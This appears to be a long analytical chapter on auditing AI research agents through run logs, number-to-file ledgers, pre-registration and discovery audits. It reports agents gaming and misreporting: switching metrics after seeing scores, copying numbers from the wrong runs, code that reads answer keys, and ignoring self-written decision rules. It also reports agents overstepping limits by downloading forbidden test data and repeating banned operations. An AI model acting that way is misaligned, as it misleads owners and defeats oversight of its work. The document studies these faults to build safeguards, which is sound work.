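Writing a paper adds stages at which an agent can go wrong, but it doesn't necessarily make the run longer. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents' median run times ranged from 1.3 to 19.5 hours, while Claude Fable 5 spent almost nine days on its NanoGPT record. Longer runs in that study had lower integrity scores, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no clear effect of run length after accounting for the agent and the problem.

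The grading also differs, as NanoGPT agents got credit for every step they saved. If they had needed to match the human record of 2,600 steps, all 153 runs would have failed, and the results would look as discouraging as those in *Into the Unknown*. Researchers can also set a fixed metric most easily for problems they already understand well, so fixed-target tasks are not a random sample of research.

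### An experiment that would isolate it

A fair test would give the same agent the same task, data and budget, and vary only where the metric comes from. In the question-answering case, the runs could be split at random among three conditions:

- **Supplied:** the owner gives the agent a metric.
- **Self-chosen:** the agent gets the request to "improve" the system and commits to a metric before it runs any experiments.
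- **Inherited:** a new agent gets a metric from one of the self-chosen runs, presented as the owner's instruction.

The inherited condition separates the effect of the metric from the effect of choosing it. If inherited and self-chosen runs both do worse than supplied ones, the agents are probably choosing bad metrics. If only the self-chosen runs do worse, the metrics are fine, and the problem comes from the agent having to choose a metric or departing more readily from one it chose itself.

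The final comparison needs a measure that no run has optimised, such as how often real users say an answer solved their problem when they don't know which condition produced it. Using the owner's metric would unfairly favour the runs that were given it. Agents could also choose better metrics than the owner, as Arcadia's agents did when they built harder tests for their backdoors.

Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need many runs. Suppose 30% of runs with a self-chosen goal and 50% of runs with a supplied goal produce a useful improvement. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 90 runs per condition, by the formula used earlier for comparing two accuracies. It would take more if the runs were repeated attempts at a few tasks, because results on the same task tend to be similar.

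An outside program should compute the scores in half of the runs in each condition, and the agent should report its own in the other half. If unsupported numbers are equally common whether the metric is supplied or chosen by the agent, but rare when the program does the scoring, then the way to prevent them is to measure results independently, not to set a better target.

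## What the record of a run must contain

A run log is a time-ordered record of everything a pipeline tried, including failures and changes of plan. A reader can use it to see how many changes the agent tried before it got a score, and whether it changed metrics along the way. The score alone doesn't show this, even if an outside program computes it, which stops the agent from inventing it.

### What to record, and why

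Each item below exposes a fault that a finished paper can hide:

| Item | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| The original request, word for word | The result answers a different question |
| Each metric the agent considered, and its reason for choosing one | The choice was arbitrary, and another metric might reverse the conclusion |
| Each change of metric, its time, and the scores the agent had already seen | The agent picked the metric that favoured its result |
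| Every run, including crashes and discarded changes | The reported gain is the best of many lucky scores |
| The version of the data, and which examples the run used | The agent tested on an easy subset or on data it made up |
| The code and settings of each run | The experiment differs from the one in the paper |
| The seeds | The agent reran an experiment until it got a good score |
| Every access to test or holdout data | The search had already used the data meant to check it |
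| The run and output file behind each reported number | The number is real but belongs to another experiment |

The software that launches the experiments should record everything except the agent's reasons, which only the agent can supply. An agent that misreports results in a paper could also misreport them in a log.

Here is an invented log for the question-answering system:

| Time | Event | Code, data and seed | Result | File |
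|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Request: "Improve the question-answering system" | – | – | request.txt |
| 09:04 | Metrics considered: accuracy, speed, retrieval recall, judge's rating. Chosen: accuracy. Agent's reason: users need correct answers | – | – | plan.txt |
| 09:40 | Run 1: original system | Code A, all 500 questions, seed 1 | 350 right (70%), rating 7.0 | run1.json |
| 09:45 | Run 2: fetch 20 passages | Code B, all 500 questions, seed 1 | Crashed: out of memory | run2.txt |
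| 10:42 | Run 3: fetch 20 passages, memory fault fixed | Code C, all 500 questions, seed 1 | 365 right (73%), rating 7.0. Kept | run3.json |
| 10:45 | Run 4: smaller model | Code D, questions 1–50 only, seed 1 | 37 right (74%), rating 6.6. Discarded: too few questions | run4.json |
| 11:30 | Run 5: longer, more confident answers | Code E, all 500 questions, seed 1 | 345 right (69%), rating 8.1. Discarded | run5.json |
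| 11:42 | Metric changed from accuracy to judge's rating. Agent's reason: accuracy is too noisy. Scores already seen: runs 1–5 | – | Run 5 restored as best version | plan.txt |
| 12:15 | First access to the holdout | Code E, 300 new questions, seed 1 | 207 right (69%), rating 8.0 | holdout1.json |
| 12:40 | Report: "The rating rose from 7.0 to 8.1" | – | – | run1.json, run5.json |

The sentence in the final report is true, and both numbers come from the right files. But the agent had chosen accuracy before it saw any scores, and it switched to the judge's rating 12 minutes after run 5 got the highest rating and the lowest accuracy of any full run. The owner, who may well have wanted correct answers, would do better with run 3. The log also prevents the smaller mistake of choosing run 4, which has the highest accuracy in the table but was scored on only 50 questions.

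Software can already keep much of this record. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes *Paper-replication*, a system that sends every substantive run through a recorder. The recorder links each output to its code, configuration and seed, and stores hashes of those files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a later edit produces a different hash. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a lab notebook that chains its hashes together so that changes to old entries are detectable. The notebook also marks gaps in its record, such as files over 512 megabytes, which it doesn't hash.

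The record of a run must contain the original plan and what actually ran, not just a note that the run "completed". *Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 attempts to reproduce scientific work and identified five kinds of failure that can occur in a program that finishes without an error. The most common were leaving out part of the experiment (53.3%) and quietly weakening the protocol (20.0%). A reader can spot either only by comparing the plan with what ran.

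### Do logs help a reviewer find faults?

Luo and colleagues tested this on projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each project as having the fault or not. In one condition, they gave the model the request, the finished paper and some rules for detecting that fault. In the other, they also gave it the logs and the code.

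| Fault | Accuracy with paper only | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable dataset | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the model detected faults about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code improved detection of every fault, but the model still wrongly flagged 30% of clean projects. That is a serious problem if faults are less common than in this test. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a fault, the model would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the 900 clean ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

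The team also planted two of the faults, leaked test data and misused metrics, by hand because they were rare or absent in the systems' own work. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. Planted faults may leave a clearer trace than accidental ones. Accuracy rose by 34.5 and 24.5 points for the planted faults but by only 15 and 16.5 points for the other two, and these smaller gains may be a better guide to real projects. The researchers also told the model which fault to look for each time. They gave it the logs and the code together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped more.

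Newer models are much better at finding false claims when the records are well organised. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems, falsified 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked a GPT-5.6 model to find the false ones. The team's own system saves each step as a checkpoint containing the query, the result and a snapshot of any code. The model got an F1 score of 0.965 with those checkpoints, compared with 0.268 with the report alone. A score of 1 means finding every false claim and flagging no true one.

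The model did worse on the other two systems' records, even when they contained the evidence. One falsified report omitted a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. In another case, three of the six audits missed that a figure had grown from 44.3% to 58.7%. The relevant summary only pointed to another file that held the true value.

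Queen and colleagues tested their own system, and every false claim contradicted something in the records. The test therefore measured how well a model can look things up, which is easier than judging whether an experiment made sense.

They also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 errors each. The four who also had the checkpoints and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5. With such small groups, the size of the gap is uncertain, and nobody tested people who had the checkpoints but no AI help.

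Good records can also help repair a run. In an earlier round of the same project, the research agent downloaded test data against its instructions. An auditor traced some stored predictions to that download and identified the round. The team blocked the relevant web addresses and resumed from the checkpoint at the end of round 5. If they had kept only a list of scores, they would probably have had to start again.

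### The Philadelphia Fed protocol

Shin's protocol, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in August 2026, builds the record into the search. It uses four files, much as autoresearch does:

- **An instruction contract** gives the agent its goal, its rules and a budget of experiments.
- **An unchangeable evaluator** fixes the data and the score. For each forecast, it gives the agent's script only the data that would have been available at the time.
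- **A single editable script** is the only file the agent may change.
- **A complete log** has a row for every attempt, with its score, a one-line description and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or saw it crash.

The agent adds the row before it decides whether to keep the change, so a failed attempt stays on record even if the run is interrupted at that point. After the search, the researcher scores the chosen script once on held-out data.

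Shin tried the protocol on predictions of economic growth in the euro area by 23 professional forecasters. He wanted to combine the predictions into one forecast with a smaller error. A simple average is surprisingly hard to beat. An existing method called peLASSO drops some forecasters and moves the weights of the rest towards equality, but it has two settings that nobody knew how to choose without seeing the outcomes first. Under the contract, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had to find a rule for choosing them.

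Three separate runs made 661 attempts in total. The table shows the typical size of each method's errors relative to the simple average, so anything below 1 is an improvement:

| Method | Search data (2000–2016) | Holdout (2017–2025) | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best earlier method on the search data | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
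| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three runs beat the earlier methods on the search data. On the holdout, Run 2's 49% reduction in error shrank to 19%, and Run 3 did worse than the simple average. The holdout covers only 36 quarters, so these results are uncertain. The one-sided p-values for Runs 1 and 2 are 0.18 and 0.13. When Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer official figures, Run 3 did slightly better than the simple average, at 0.962. Shin assembled the holdout only after the search had ended, but the language model may have learned about some of the years it covers in training.

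The log shows that the agent abandoned peLASSO in run 2, which can't be seen from the scores. The agent's contract prohibited combining peLASSO with other methods, but it also suggested "combining previous near-misses" and trying "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. The new method ranked the forecasters by recent accuracy, took the median of the best ones and corrected the result for its latest error. That correction accounts for most of the gain, since without it the relative error on the holdout was 0.990.

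So the best result doesn't answer the question in the contract. The intermediate versions that stayed closest to peLASSO did slightly worse than the simple average on the holdout, at 1.005 to 1.027. The search did not find a reliable way to tune peLASSO, though someone who only wants a good forecast may not mind.

Shin distinguishes rules that a program can check, such as which file the agent edits, from rules that require judgement, such as not combining methods. The protocol can't prevent an agent from breaking a rule that requires judgement, but it makes the breach visible.

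The log could be better. The agent writes each row, copying the score from the evaluator's output, and the log has no column for the time or the agent's reasons. A crash gets an error of 0.0000, which would look like a perfect forecast to anyone who sorted the table by score. Shin excludes crashes from the comparisons. Shin also saved the code of each attempt, so someone with the original folder could rerun the attempts, but the public archive has only the logs and the final code.

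### Linking numbers to files

Even with a complete log, an agent can copy the wrong number into its paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most unsupported numbers were real values from another experiment, metric or run. They also found that searching the files for a number fails to catch 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

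Their own program compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching value in the files. It accepts the match only if slightly different numbers would match less well. Of the 85 claims it certified in the hand-labelled samples, 78 were sound. But it could certify only about 23% of claims, and most of the rest were also sound. Reconstructing the links between the paper's numbers and the files afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for saving them when the agent writes the paper.

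Agents may find it less tedious than people do to record where each number came from. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) examined a notebook that both people and agents had used. The studies people wrote by hand lost the link between the data file and the stored number. Two agents recorded the source file and job for every number they reported, but in ordinary text, which is harder for a program to check than a dedicated field.

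*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, describes a much larger project in which 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that agents auditing headline findings from the saved files reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total.

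The corrections are encouraging, but there was no comparison group without a ledger, so the ledger may not have caused them. The agents' own journal provides better evidence that access to the underlying work matters. Its reviewers saw only the text and couldn't tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. They objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

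When the review panel was out of service, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it found that each submission's code did not match its claims. One program looked up the answer key, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was no longer statistically significant.

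A ledger can confirm where a number came from without showing what it means. Maier reports that agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it gets too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Every point on that plot could have linked to the right file. Similarly, 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results presented a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect.

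### Records too long or obscure to read

A complete record is of little use if nobody can read and understand it. Each of Arcadia's runs produced a couple of hundred submissions, and the agents' descriptions became harder to follow as a run went on. A title from late in one run referred to "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". The agents had invented names for their own variations, and an outsider would have to read most of the earlier submissions to understand them.

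A correct record can still be unreadable. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes mathematicians trying to extract a human-readable proof from a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that nobody yet understands. They can rely on the result in the meantime because a computer has checked it, but no such check exists for whether a series of experiments supports its conclusion.

One proposed remedy is to have the agent submit written instructions, have a second agent build from them, and score the result. Vague instructions would lower the score, which gives the first agent a reason to be clear. But two copies of the same model might understand jargon that a person wouldn't, so people would still have to test whether they can follow the instructions.

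AI auditors can search more than a person can, but they also raise the false alarms described above. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes testing any logging system by giving reviewers papers with and without the records and measuring how long they take to find unsupported claims. Reviewers will probably ignore records that don't save them time. The paper also notes that important records need privacy controls and protection against tampering, which can conflict when a log contains personal data.

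### Recorded failures that agents repeat

Agents don't always follow the record either. In Amazon's book-clustering system, training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) made the model fit its training data too closely. The instructions said so and told the agent not to test 100 epochs again. Chandran and colleagues report that the agent still tested it at least six times over several runs, often reasoning that the context was different this time. In the recommendation system, an agent used a forbidden file operation six times in four iterations before any training had finished.

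The team calls this memory decay and attributes it partly to the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, and partly to the model's tendency to rationalise. Storing the findings permanently and passing them to each new run made the repeats less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

Repeating a failed experiment is sometimes right if the rest of the program has changed, as it had before Claude Opus 5's NanoGPT record. A log should therefore include the conditions under which each experiment failed. The software that launches experiments could then block an exact repeat until the agent names what has changed. The software could enforce this rule every time, whereas Amazon's written ban relied on the agent to obey it.

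### Reasons that may not explain the choice

The agent's account of why it did something is the least reliable part of a log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research from 2023 showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer, even when it has no incentive to deceive. In the sample log, the agent said it dropped accuracy because accuracy was too noisy. That might be the real reason, or the model might have chosen another metric because its number was higher and then produced a plausible explanation.

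Changing the conditions of a run is a better way to find out what influenced a choice than reading the logs. Agent Laboratory's logs showed when it chose the shape metric, but Luo and colleagues had to reverse the list of metrics to discover that its order mattered. Twenty logs from runs with the shape metric listed first would have shown a consistent choice, perhaps with a sensible reason each time.

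Partway through a run, Arcadia copied an agent's conversation and questioned the copy about its work, including whether it would behave differently without competition. The original agent continued without seeing the questions. A judge model then scored, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's stated goal and its behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

This helped Arcadia decide where to look. It found the lapses in its first run by checking where the score dropped, and high scores led it to stretches of real work in the rerun of the essay task, which the researcher had written off. The questions can also be asked after the run, using a saved conversation, which is a good reason to keep the conversations in full.

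But the answers alone are weak evidence. Arcadia acknowledges that the agent could lie. The question about competition hints at what the researchers suspect, so it may shape the answer. The score comes from a judge model, and the judges in Arcadia's essay task were inconsistent. Arcadia also found the misbehaviour by looking where the score dropped, so it could easily have missed anything that left the score high.

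A program can count how many submissions are nearly identical to earlier ones, and researchers can compare that count with the copy's account from the same point in the run. If the account describes careful research while the original is resubmitting the same draft, the researchers should trust the count.

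## Pre-registration for automated experiments

A run log can show that an agent switched metrics after seeing its scores, but by then the agent has already drawn its conclusion. Pre-registration happens before the experiment's data exist, or at least before anyone can see them. Researchers write down their question, metric and analysis, and file a time-stamped copy that they can't edit.

The timing of registration matters because someone who has already seen the data can look for an analysis that gives the result they want, then register that result as a prediction. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) therefore distinguishes prospective registration, before a study starts, from retrospective registration, after researchers have begun enrolling participants or even finished the analysis. A retrospective registration also has a time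 stamp, but it doesn't prevent researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data.

### Evidence from human research

Medicine adopted registration early. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 an international committee of medical editors made prospective registration a condition for considering a trial for publication. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was prospectively registered, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were prospectively registered, and 2 (8%) showed such a benefit.

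Other things also changed over those decades, and newer drugs may have offered less additional benefit. But 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered one. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that measure as the main outcome, and the success rate might have looked much the same as before.

Psychologists have gone further with registered reports. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. If it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. More than 300 journals now offer this. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports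 and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Pre-registration has a weaker record outside registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before its results are known. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 against 116) and more often used a power calculation to choose the sample size (55% against 23%).

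Researchers who choose to register may differ from those who don't, which could bias this comparison. Still, it suggests that the promise to publish may account for much of the effect of registered reports. An automated pipeline makes a kind of publication decision whenever it picks a run to report, so it should commit both to running the registered test and to reporting it, whatever the result.

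### Switched outcomes

Outcome switching means reporting a different outcome from the registered one. It is a problem when researchers don't disclose the change, since they may have made it after seeing the results. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked each of the 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against its protocol or registry entry. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare such changes.

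Fifty-eight of the trials had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the registered primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter.

Other researchers have found the same problem on a larger scale. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* pools results from 6,314 studies, mostly clinical trials, and estimates that 29% to 37% have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Some of these may be harmless changes that the researchers disclosed, since many of the checks didn't record disclosure. But disclosure seems to be rare. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* found 51 trials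 with substantive changes to their outcomes, and in 90% of them neither the registry nor the paper disclosed the change.

The switches also tend to favour positive findings. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, cite a study of trials in high-impact journals in which 54 of 82 major discrepancies (66%) favoured a significant result. They also describe a trial reanalysed under eight definitions of bleeding, which gave odds ratios from 0.23 to 0.94 (1 means no effect). A registration that names only "bleeding" would permit any of these results, just as one that names only "accuracy" would let an agent score itself on the first 50 questions.

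### When pilots cost almost nothing

The cost of recruiting people limits how many versions of an experiment researchers can try, but experiments with AI agents don't have this limit. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that registration is more necessary, not pointless, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A researcher can easily search for a version that works, and nobody will see the search. Publishing the final code doesn't help, because it reproduces only the chosen version.

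Vaccaro writes about experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, but the argument also applies to agents that do the research. To show the size of the problem, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on the version.

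Suppose an agent secretly tests 1,000 useless changes to the question-answering system on the same 500 questions. About 50 will pass a one-sided test at the 5% level by luck. The agent picks one of these, registers a prediction that it will beat the original, and runs the registered test on the same 500 questions. If the system's answers don't vary between runs, the change will pass again. On new questions, it would have only a 5% chance of passing. Secret pilot tests can therefore make registration worthless if the registered test reuses their data, but they do little harm otherwise.

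Secret registrations are harmful even with new data. If the agent privately registered 20 useless changes and tested each on its own new questions, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass. The owner can prevent this by keeping control of the new questions and allowing one registered test.

Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their pilots: how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. A person could lie about this, but in an automated pipeline the software that launches experiments can supply the count. Researchers who plan to check their result on several models or prompts must list them all beforehand and report the outcome for each. A result that holds on all three models tested is much stronger evidence than one that holds on three of six when only those three are reported.

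Another difficulty is that an agent may ignore or change a plan it wrote itself. In the immigration study described earlier, Claude Code wrote decision rules and then ignored them when its instructions favoured one answer. *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, warns that an agent may modify the success criteria or declare success on incomplete results. The agent can draft the plan, but a person should approve it, and a program that the agent can't edit should store it and apply the decision rule.

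Some systems already implement part of pre-registration. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an "inquiry contract" that freezes a prediction before the experiment that tests it. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent must log its motivation, the exact change and the budget before it submits an experiment. The log fixes which idea the agent is testing, but a pre-registration must also state what result would count as success.

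*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), about agents that manage computer servers, gives an example of such a rule. Before the runs, the researchers wrote down that they would continue if two of three tests were significant, release a limited version if the results were mixed, and change direction if they were null. Such rules are still unusual. According to Ding and colleagues, the steps that current research agents most often omit include pre-registering the main comparison and disclosing every test they tried.

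### Preregistering for the next LLM

Many studies use a language model as a measuring instrument. For example, the model labels thousands of texts, and researchers test a hypothesis on the labels. The texts and the model are available from the start, so the researchers can keep rewording the prompt until the labels support their hypothesis. Ordinary pre-registration can't prevent this, because they can see the labels before they register.

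Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register all of them, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model released after the registration.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

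The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It can include a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a limit on unusable answers. The registration also includes rules for how to handle an unusable answer and when to give up on a model and move to the next.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The reviews predate widely available language models, so the true rate is presumably 0%. In the second, models judged which day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. No diet took place between the two days, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

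The team tried 11 configurations, meaning combinations of prompt and settings, on 20 models. They counted a configuration as "hacked" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs. The mitigation rate is the share of these false findings that disappear on the next model. If H(m, c) is 1 when configuration c gives a false finding on model m and 0 when it doesn't, then

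mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists},

where # means "the number of" and next(m, c) is the next model released that gives usable answers under c. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it read them in batches of ten. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled none that way, so the protocol would have blocked this false finding. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 3% with the same prompt, but the next model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that one would have got through.

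| Task | False findings | Blocked on the next model | Mitigation rate (95% interval) | Share of all usable results that were false findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (54% to 88%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58% to 84%) | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the team's published results, helps explain the mitigation rates. On the food diaries, a configuration that produced a false finding on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time, barely above the 24% rate for all configurations, so most of these findings were probably due to chance. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% almost a third of the time. On the peer reviews, false findings recurred 26% of the time, compared with a rate of 12% across all results, so some prompts did lead to false findings on successive models.

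The protocol can block lucky and manipulated results, but it can't reduce the error rate below that of the test itself. The 53% threshold is lenient. A conventional test at the 5% level would require 59%, which only 2 of the 44 false findings reached.

The team also followed its own protocol. It registered the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had given false findings on the previous model, and six of these failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases from one pair of models, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 97%.

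Some researchers might try to beat the protocol by registering whichever configuration had misled the latest model most, or the most models so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or more under both strategies. When the team added real effects to the food diaries, the next model detected them about as often as the original model did on a second measurement. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false finding under at least one configuration.

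The protocol suits studies in which a language model takes the measurements. The owner of the question-answering system could use it if the metric were a judge model's rating. It wouldn't help with a metric that compares answers with a fixed key, because a new model provides no new questions. It also doesn't correct sampling error in the data. If the 100 food diaries happened to include too many light second days, every accurate model would repeat that error.

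### The Discovery Certification Protocol

A registered test can establish that an agent's result is better than the baseline. It doesn't show whether the agent needed its experiments to get there, or could have reached the same score from general knowledge. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose an audit of that question, the Discovery Certification Protocol. Before the run, researchers register the model, the starting information, the tools, the budgets, the baseline, the stopping rules and the analysis. The audit then has up to three gates:

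- **Gate 1** checks that the result is useful. On sealed data, the lower confidence limit of its gain over the baseline must be at least the smallest useful gain.
- **Gate 2** checks whether other agents can match it without the experiments. Fresh agents get the same model, starting information and budget, and any web pages the original agent saw, but not its history or any new measurements. They may use any method. If even one comes within a registered margin of the original score, the claim fails.
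- **Gate 3**, which is optional, checks whether feedback helps. Pairs of agents start from the same point, and one of each pair gets real measurements while the other gets uninformative messages.

Passing the first two gates earns a "Core" pass, and passing all three also earns an "Evidence" pass.

Even if every attempt at Gate 2 fails, the next one might succeed. If each attempt has probability p of matching the score, the chance that 96 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)⁹⁶. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives the upper limit on p, with 99% confidence:

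1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 0.0468.

The audits had registered a maximum of 0.05, which would have needed at least 90 attempts without a success.

Two of the audits used real datasets, one on yacht hulls and one on radar signals. Each offered 16 ways to build a prediction model, formed by turning four options on or off. The agent already knew how well two of these models worked, measured eight more and predicted the remaining six. Its score depended on how accurately the completed table of 16 results showed the effect of changing each option.

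| Dataset | Original agent's score | Score needed to match it | Best of 96 fresh agents | Matches when fresh agents could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hulls | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.464 | 9 of 30 |
| Radar signals | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.417 | 16 of 30 |

Both audits earned a Core pass. It isn't surprising that the fresh agents failed, because they had to guess 14 of the 16 values. But the original agent did more than copy its measurements into the table. For the yacht data, entering its eight measurements and filling the other six places with an average would have scored only 0.299.

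The audit can also reject a claim. In a packing puzzle called the knapsack problem, a fresh agent given no feedback found two solutions that matched the original score, so the claim failed at Gate 2.

The limit of 0.0468 from a Core pass applies only to a single attempt by one model with a small budget, in these cases up to three sessions of four minutes each. If the true probability were that high, 15 attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one match. A rarer route that succeeded in one attempt in 100 would go unnoticed in 96 attempts 38% of the time.

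A Core pass also does not mean that the process is reliable. With real measurements, fresh agents matched the yacht score in only 30% of trials. The Evidence decision was inconclusive for both datasets, partly because 30 pairs gave wide intervals for the effect of feedback.

The registered controls for these two datasets were also weak. In all 45 control runs for each dataset, an agent copied a marker from one file to another. This shows that the agents could read and write files, but not that they could have solved the problem given enough information. Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves and issued no formal certificate, which would require an independent authority. The audit also takes the metric as given and doesn't check whether the discovery is new.

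### A registration for the question-answering system

Suppose that pharmacists use the question-answering system, and that the agent has finished searching and recommends fetching 20 passages instead of 5. A complete registration could fit on one page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does fetching 20 passages instead of 5 increase the share of pharmacists' questions that the system answers correctly? |
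| Decision | Switch to 20 passages if the 90% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy is wholly above 0 and extends to 2 points or more, and both guard metrics pass. Otherwise stay with 5. |
| Versions and pilots | Both versions of the code are frozen. The agent tried 200 variants on the original 500 questions, and the log of those runs is attached. |
| Primary metric | Correct answers divided by all questions. A script compares each answer with a key that two pharmacists write before either version runs. A missing answer counts as wrong. |
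| Guard metrics | The average time per answer is at most 7 seconds. Accuracy on questions about doses, expected to be about 600 of the total, falls by no more than 3 points. |
| Smallest effect of interest | 2 percentage points. |
| Sample size | 2,200 questions, each answered once by both versions. |
| Stopping rule | The test runs once, after all 2,200 questions have arrived. Nobody sees partial scores. After a computer failure, the run resumes with the same code and questions. |
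| Holdout | The first 2,200 different questions that pharmacists submit after the registration date. The owner holds them, and the agent can't access them. |
| Meaning of a null | If the interval is wholly below 2 points, any gain is too small to matter. If it includes both 0 and 2, the test is inconclusive. Either result applies only to this version of the change. |
| Changing the metric | Before the test, the owner may approve a dated amendment with a reason. After it starts, a new metric can't affect the decision, and any claim based on one needs new questions. The report always includes the original metric. |

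If the two versions disagree on 10% of the questions, the interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the measured gain. Suppose the new version wins 130 of the 220 disagreements and loses 90. The gain is 40 questions, or 1.8 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.9, so the owner switches if the guard metrics pass. If the new version instead wins 115 and loses 105, the interval is −0.7 to 1.6, and any gain is too small to matter.

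With these numbers, a useless change has about a 5% chance of meeting the accuracy condition, and a true two-point gain has about a 91% chance. If the versions disagree on 20% of the questions, the test is less decisive, and a useless change would give an inconclusive result about 28% of the time.

### Bad metrics, lost freedom and ignored plans

Registration gives people a chance to criticise a metric before anyone has a result to defend. The guard metrics can also catch some kinds of damage if somebody anticipated them. But a registered metric can still be bad. Amazon's team could have registered the coherence of its book clusters, and the useless one-book clusters would have passed.

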